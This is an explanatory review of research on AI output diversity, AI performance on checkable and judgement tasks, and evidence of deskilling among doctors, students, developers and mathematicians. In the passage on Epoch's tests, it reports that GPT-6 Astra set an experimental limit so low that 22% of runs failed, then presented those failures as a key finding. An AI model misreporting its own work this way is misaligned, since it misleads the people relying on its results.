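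Xie and Xie found the same pattern in text. They had ChatGPT write new versions of 2,000 scientific abstracts, giving it the paper's subject, its title, a summary of the abstract or the full abstract. The less information ChatGPT received, the more alike the new abstracts were. They were nearly as varied as the originals only when ChatGPT was refining the full abstract. This agrees with the model by Castro and colleagues, in which people who explain what they want get more varied speeches.

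The income test is weaker evidence of a flaw, because good predictions should vary less than reality. Adding random differences to the predictions for the two lawyers would make them more varied but less accurate. Xie and Xie also blame a model's limited number of parameters, but a bell curve has only two, its average and standard deviation, and can still produce random incomes with a realistic spread. Their argument about temperature is stronger, since developers often set it below 1 to make a model more reliable, which also makes its answers less varied.

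Even if AI output moves towards the average in content, it need not be average in quality, since the most typical answer may also be the right one. Xie and Xie expect "an abundance of high-quality yet routine creations". They worry that people who can easily get a good result may stop trying for an extraordinary one. In the toy example, this would lower the best score while the average rose.

### What AI can do when the answer is checkable

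Recent results in mathematics show that AI can do more than return an average of what people already know. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lists important open problems that AI agents (language models with tools, such as the ability to run programs) have solved. They include the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down, and a conjecture about percolation, the study of when random connections join up into an endless network. Nobody had a proof of either for a model to copy. In some of the listed cases, the people who prompted the agents had no formal mathematical expertise.

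Chandra and colleagues then tested agents on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics. A world expert could do a typical one in about a day or less, but specialists in neighbouring fields would need much longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 each, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 46. The researchers had at first marked several of Astra's answers wrong, but when the experts rechecked them, they found that Astra was right and their own solutions contained subtle errors.

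The problems were hard but not especially original. Chandra and colleagues call them "turn-the-crank" research, in which a physicist uses known techniques to extend an existing result. The researchers also had to make some of the questions more specific before giving them to an agent. One expert asked for the rate at which hypothetical particles called axions turn into light inside a material. To get an answer they could check, the researchers added a formula for the material, the particle's speed and two values for its mass. So a person chose the question and decided what would count as an answer.

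Chandra and colleagues say that agents are worse at making those choices. When asked for new problems, they focus too much on details that people might find uninteresting. They also aren't good at replacing a problem that proves too hard with an easier one that is just as interesting. The researchers base this on their own experience and conversations, and say they can't quantify it.

A reliable check also makes variety more useful. If a computer can test a proof, a mathematician can generate a hundred attempts and keep the one that works, even if the other 99 are nonsense. But to find the best of a hundred essays, someone has to read and judge them.

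### Work that requires judgement

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including designing charts, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, then had one attempt at each task with no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye warn that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it. Fable's chart was cluttered with information, while a human designer's was simple. In one experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported those failures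 as a key finding about the models it was testing.

Kelly Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in the November round met the standard for employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

The models also preferred their own output to better human work. This matters because an obvious way to improve on a first attempt is to produce many and have a model choose the best. If the model chooses poorly, more attempts won't help much, and the hundred toy designs are worth little more than one.

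These results are evidence that AI work can be mediocre by professional standards, as one research group defines them. Many people couldn't meet those standards either, so someone with no design training might still get a better chart from Fable than they could make themselves.

Models are also improving quickly on work with no simple answer key. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and graphic design, and human evaluators compare the results with a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent's work was at least as good as the professional's on 2.5% of projects when the test came out, and that share rose to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5. The professional still did better on more than four projects in five.

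### Cases that don't fit the distinction

These results suggest that AI does best when there is a clear way to check the answer and worst when quality depends on taste, though both patterns have exceptions.

The strategy game Slay the Spire has a clear standard because the player either wins or loses. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its games at the basic difficulty. At the hardest setting, it won only 17% and the best model won 20%, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players. The final result doesn't show which of hundreds of earlier choices was a mistake.

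However, AI models can already do some tasks that involve taste. Epoch dropped a basic chart task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. After Chakrabarty and colleagues trained ChatGPT on an author's complete works, trained writers preferred its passages slightly more often than human ones. In both cases the model had a fairly narrow target, either a simple chart or one author's style.

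Every statement in a piece of tax advice can pass a check while the advice as a whole is worse than a good accountant's. The AI company Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) gives the example of Anna, who moved out of her flat in August 2024 and wanted to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly concluded that either date would meet the residence rule for a tax break on up to $250,000 of profit. It didn't mention that she would stop meeting the rule around the end of August 2027, which could make a long delay very expensive.

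A better predictor of an answer's quality may be how much of what a good answer requires is already in the request. The physics problems specified nearly everything, while Anna's question left out the risk she most needed to hear about. This would also explain why the best models do badly on large, messy projects. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a test in which models had to work from thousands of messages, transcripts and data files. Claude Fable 5 did best, but met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. The test is strict, since missing one detail counts as a failure, but the advice Anna received was also wrong because it missed a detail.

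The predictor doesn't explain why Slay the Spire is difficult, since the game's rules and goal are completely explicit. The difficulty probably comes from planning over a long series of moves.

### What ordinary users get

These tests don't reflect how people use AI when they type a short question into a chatbot. In the physics test, Astra ran at its highest reasoning setting, could search the web and write programs, and usually had up to eight hours for a problem. Fable 5.2 got the leading score on an index of difficult tasks, but each task took an average of 45 minutes, longer than almost anyone would wait for a bakery name, and cost an average of $26.54 (O’Shei, 2026, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*).

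Price also keeps some people from the strongest models. In September, *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026), from the French site Le Recul, concluded that a $20 monthly subscription didn't allow normal use of either model. Le Recul is a minor source, and subscription limits change quickly. Fable 5.2, released in November, is considerably cheaper than Fable 5.1.

Users may not lose much by getting the same answers to everyday questions. In the review *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI closely, judges that Fable 5.2 won't be appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks. A default answer about removing a stain may be as good as any model can give. The gap between the default and the best a model can give is probably larger for a business plan or a novel. Preference training widens that gap if general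 raters outvote specialists.

How people use a model also affects what they get from it. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) reports an experiment in which people were randomly assigned to study a technical subject with a language model or with traditional resources. The model improved performance on average, but the gains were very uneven. Skill at getting useful output from the model, filtering it and checking it predicted who would benefit, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People with little of this skill gained little or did worse.

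That skill has limits when users don't know what is missing. Anna would probably have learned about the deadline if she had asked how long she could delay the sale, but she had no reason to ask after being told that both of her dates were fine.

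## What happens to expertise when people rely on AI

An experienced accountant would probably have warned Anna about the August 2027 deadline, having seen other clients miss one like it. That kind of knowledge takes years of practice, and a society can lose it in three ways. Experts may get worse at work they leave to AI. Novices may miss the practice they need to become experts. And experts may stop sharing what they know.

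### Doctors who work with and without AI

The best-known evidence about practising experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for polyps, growths that sometimes turn into cancer. AI software can analyse the video during the examination and mark anything suspicious.

In August 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help detect polyps during colonoscopy. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, doctors found at least one adenoma, a polyp that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. If AI caused that fall, about 60 more patients in every thousand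 examined without it would go home with an undetected adenoma.

The fall could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points within the margin of error, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. It remained when the researchers adjusted for other factors, but the study had no comparison group, so the season, the mix of patients or some other change in those months could still account for part of it.

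A Norwegian trial reached a more reassuring result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
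|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but after adjustment for differences in how many examinations each doctor did in each phase, they ended up about where they began as a group. Three got worse, two got better and two stayed the same. In the unadjusted results, they appear to have kept more than half of the gain, but this is misleading because the three doctors with the lowest detection rates at the start did very few examinations in the last phase.

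The trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss of skill. Once the experienced doctors stopped using the AI, their odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been, with a margin of error from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish figure was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89), so the two ranges overlap. The less experienced doctors also took about two years to complete the trial, and ordinary learning in that time could have hidden some loss of skill.

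The designs also differed in that the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would be reassuring if a hospital's system broke down for a month, but less so for ordinary practice, because hospitals that buy such a system usually intend to keep it. Their doctors still have to notice what the AI misses, and neither study measured how well they do so.

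In a third study, Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years after AI was introduced and found that they detected no less when working without it. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls the result reassuring. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years is long enough for doctors to improve for unrelated reasons. Only the doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved.

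### Learning when the AI gives the answer

Researchers can test many more novices than the few doctors a colonoscopy study can follow, and can assign them to AI at random. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. During mathematics practice, one group used GPT Base, which worked like an ordinary chatbot. Another used GPT Tutor, which gave hints, and a third had textbooks but no AI.

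GPT Base, an AI tool, raised students' scores in maths practice by 48%. When they later sat an exam without it, they scored 17% lower than students who had never had AI. PsyPost reports that most had simply asked for the answers. GPT Base got only 51% of those right, so many students had copied mistakes. The result might therefore be a poor guide to newer models that seldom get school maths wrong.

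More recent experiments suggest that correct answers can do harm as well. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three trials with 1,222 American adults. Half or slightly more of each trial's participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar while they worked on fractions or reading questions. The researchers had given it the fraction problems and their solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the correct answer. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

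| Trial | Solved after AI | Solved without ever having AI | Skipped after AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial exaggerates the effect because more weak participants stayed in the AI group. To exclude people who couldn't do basic fractions, the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. In the second trial, everyone first took a short test without AI, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping in that trial could be due to chance.

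These results reflect both ability and effort. Skipped problems count as unsolved, so giving up could explain up to about half of each gap. Effort probably matters most in the reading trial, because five practice questions can hardly teach an adult to read better. Participants received the same pay regardless of their scores, and some may not have felt like trying after losing a convenient tool. People with an exam to pass might behave differently. The researchers tested everyone within minutes, so they don't know whether the effect lasts until the next day.

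In the second trial, 61% of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. They later solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints or explanations. Because people chose how to use the AI, this difference doesn't show that asking for hints protected their skills. The 37 people who had access to the AI but didn't use it solved 89%, compared with 77% in the group that never had it. Neither group got help from the AI, so the 37 were presumably more capable or more determined to begin with.

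### Learning to program

The same pattern appears among software developers. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied how developers learn Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. The 52 participants, mostly junior engineers, completed two tasks with Trio. Some had an assistant based on GPT-4o, and the others had only documentation and web search. On a quiz immediately afterwards, the AI group scored about 50% and the others about 65%, according to The Decoder. Anthropic, where the research was done, gives the gap as 17%, evidently meaning percentage points.

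The AI group was only slightly faster, finishing in about 23 minutes rather than 25, a difference that could be chance. InfoQ (2026) reports that developers who asked the AI about concepts scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. As with the fractions, the better learners may have chosen to ask questions.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) retested 55 students after 48 hours to see whether such losses last. Of those who had worked without AI, 65% could accurately recall a line of the code they had handed in, compared with 45% of those who had used AI. About 41% of the AI users couldn't recall any line. People remember a line better if they wrote it themselves, so this is a weak test of whether they understood the program. The students without AI also spent nearly twice as long on the last task, so a fairer comparison would let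 the AI users spend the time they saved on further practice.

The most widely discussed study of this kind is weaker than any of these. In 2025, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. The ChatGPT users showed the least connectivity between brain regions, and few could quote from an essay they had just finished. The researchers called the possible long-term harm "cognitive debt".

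"Your Brain on ChatGPT" tested for a "cognitive debt" by having ChatGPT users write without it, but only 18 people came back for that session. The ChatGPT users were compared with people who had already written three essays unaided, so practice could explain much of the difference. Lower brain connectivity is also to be expected when people do less of the work, and it doesn't show that they have become less able to do it.

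### Assistants that teach

Students with GPT Tutor did 127% better in practice than students without AI, and about as well in the exam. The safeguards therefore removed nearly all the harm, but students showed no visible gain in what they could do on their own. A school that judged the tool by homework scores would have greatly overestimated how much it helped students learn.

Besides its hints, GPT Tutor had material from teachers that GPT Base lacked, according to Knowledge at Wharton. The trial therefore can't separate the benefit of having to work things out from the benefit of getting correct guidance.

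*AI Cosmos* (2026) compared another system designed for learning with a plain AI assistant. People who used the learning system learned more, by 0.56 standard deviations, though the margin of error is wide (0.10 to 1.05). The system's advantage over a language model that acted as a teacher was 0.34 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Every group had AI, so the experiment shows that a tool's design affects how much people learn, but not that they learn more with AI than without it.

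A workplace study provides better evidence that people can learn from AI. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that was introducing an AI assistant, which passed on successful agents' methods to novices by suggesting replies they could use or ignore. With the assistant, agents solved 15% more problems per hour on average. When the software went down, agents who had been using it still worked faster than they had before it was introduced, so they had learned something they could use without it.

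One likely reason these agents learned when the Turkish students did not is that they saw good replies many times a day, had to decide whether each one fitted the customer, and soon found out whether it had worked. Their skill also consists largely of knowing what to say, which people can pick up from examples, whereas solving an equation takes steps that a finished answer doesn't show. The best agents, however, became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little.

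### Whether training rewards are to blame

The rewards used to train chatbots may contribute to a loss of skill. If raters prefer a complete answer to a hint, preference training would make chatbots give complete answers, and the people who receive them would learn less. No study described here traces a loss of skill back to these rewards.

Only the last step has good evidence. Bastani and colleagues changed how an assistant behaved and found that students' exam results changed too. Liu, Christian and colleagues argue that developers optimise chatbots for immediate helpfulness and that this weakens users' abilities, but they tested a single model and did not vary its training. The example of specialists outvoted by general raters doesn't supply the missing evidence, because it concerns which answers a model gives, not what its users learn.

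The GPT Tutor result also suggests that rewards aren't the whole explanation. A developer can instruct a chatbot that normally gives answers to give hints instead, without retraining it. The rewards would matter mainly by shaping the chatbot's default behaviour, since a student in a hurry is unlikely to ask for hints.

To test whether a model's training rewards affect how much users learn, researchers could train two versions of one model. They would reward one for the ratings users give right after an answer, and the other for how well those users do without help a week later. If students randomly assigned to the first version learned less than those assigned to the second, the difference in rewards would be the cause.

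### Questions that people no longer ask in public

A programmer who solves a problem on Stack Overflow leaves the answer for anyone who searches for it later. In 2024, Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs estimated that activity on the site had fallen by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release. They measured the fall against similar sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and against mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was not yet much help. This makes it hard to explain the fall as part of a general decline in online forums.

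The study found that experienced users cut back on posting about as much as newcomers, and that the votes posts received did not change noticeably. This suggests that the site lost more than beginners' questions, since otherwise newcomers' posts should have fallen more and the average post should have improved. Losing only beginners' questions would have done less damage, because many of them, such as how to reverse a list, had already been answered on the site.

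This doesn't quite settle whether hard questions declined too. Votes show how useful readers find a post, not how difficult it is, and an expert in one programming language asks simple questions about another. The models of early 2023 were also far weaker than current ones, which can answer many questions that would have needed a specialist then.

Inside companies, people now seem to take easy questions to AI rather than to colleagues. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) is based on interviews about how junior software developers work. AI has replaced Google, Stack Overflow and documentation as the first place they look. In 12 of 13 accounts, they had stopped asking senior colleagues about syntax, libraries or how to implement something, but still asked about business rules, project conventions and overall system design. These remaining questions concern one company's software, so their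 answers would rarely have reached a public forum anyway.

Even an easy question can be useful to the person who answers it. A senior developer who hears a junior ask about syntax may notice that the junior has misunderstood the whole task. Most of the interviewees thought they learned less deeply with AI than by reading and trial and error. One said, "I feel like I'll never be as experienced" as programmers who grew up without it. This evidence is self-reported, but it agrees with the trial results.

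Liang Lyu and colleagues, including Daron Acemoglu and Asuman Ozdaglar, who also worked on the knowledge-collapse model, compared Wikipedia articles that resembled what ChatGPT could write with articles that did not. Among new and popular articles, those ChatGPT could imitate lost more readers and edits than the others. Losing readers doesn't directly harm an encyclopedia, but it could reduce the number of future editors, since many start out as readers. However, the content most at risk is content that chatbots can already supply.

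AI also gives some experts a reason to write down what they know. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) surveyed 331 software developers at Microsoft, who described learning new skills with AI and turning their own unwritten knowledge into instructions and standards for AI agents. A new colleague could learn from those instructions too, though they usually stay inside the company. Microsoft sells AI tools, so its staff may be more enthusiastic about AI than most.

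### Mathematicians who keep their ideas to themselves

Mathematicians have a different reason to share less. Someone with a strong AI model may finish their work first. In October 2026, MIT researchers Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff published a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026), a Chinese news report on the survey, many respondents had become reluctant to discuss current work at conferences or to list future directions at the end of a paper.

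One of them described a visitor whose hosts showed him a problem they had worked on for months. Everyone agreed to tackle it together without AI, but a few days later the visitor emailed the head of the group a complete proof written by AI.

This kind of secrecy could do more damage than the loss of routine questions on a forum, because it affects unpublished ideas, which no model can have learned. The survey doesn't show how common it is. A conversation over coffee leaves no record, so researchers can't count the ideas that people now keep to themselves.

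Apprenticeship seems to be suffering as well. Some students reported that when they took a problem to their supervisor, the supervisor told them to ask AI. Others had professors send them AI-written proofs to check. Students can learn something from checking a proof, but it doesn't give them practice in finding one.

### Whether the next generation will want to learn

The survey also found that about 70% of respondents had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months, while 9% had become more likely to stay (Romero, 2026, *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*). Research motivation had fallen for 77% and risen for 10%, and 76% expected that a permanent post would be harder to get.

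The respondents chose to answer a questionnaire that had started in one department and spread, so worried mathematicians may be over-represented. People who said they intended to leave may also not do so, and moods were changing by the week. But few surveys of any profession are this lopsided, and the respondents had not yet seen AI prove the Riemann hypothesis.

In the knowledge-collapse model, people study less because good advice makes their own knowledge less valuable to them. The mathematicians give some similar reasons, but they also mention jobs. One respondent compared a postdoc who costs a university $40,000 a year with $2,000 of AI use for a professor. If the main problem is fewer academic posts, students could lose interest even in a field where human understanding remains as valuable as ever.

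In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics, argue that AI companies harm the field by treating its problems as a benchmark for their models. They call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. The proxy worked while people had to develop new ideas to solve a famous problem. Supervisors could set problems mainly to build students' skills, and hiring committees could treat a solution as a sign of insight. An AI system can now produce the solution without anyone gaining skills or insight.

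The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an extreme case. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, took about six weeks to produce a proof of a more general statement that implies the hypothesis. A computer has checked the proof, which runs to some 17 million lines of code, but when DeepTech reported on it in November 2026, nobody had yet worked out how the argument went. Mathematicians at the University of Waterloo and elsewhere had begun to write a version that people can read.

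Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, expects the medallists' objections to become less convincing over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Nguyen points out that mathematicians already accept results that no one person can fully absorb, such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof fills thousands of pages. Many people may have to work together to understand an AI system's output, as they have with human proofs.

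That is a fair reply to the idea that AI proofs are useless to mathematicians, but it depends on enough trained people wanting the job. More than half of the survey's respondents said they would leave if research became mainly a matter of understanding AI proofs. Their most common reasons for choosing mathematics were understanding a field deeply and creating or appreciating beauty, while solving problems came third. So most of them already value what the medallists want to protect, but they doubt that anyone will pay for it.

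Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, propose that departments reward understanding directly by judging candidates on talks, discussion, oral examinations and mentoring as well as papers. A student who had used a chatbot to understand the subject would do well at the blackboard, where one who had copied a proof from it would soon struggle. Such tests take a lot of senior mathematicians' time and create no new posts, but they would give students a reason to learn that doesn't depend on being faster than a machine.
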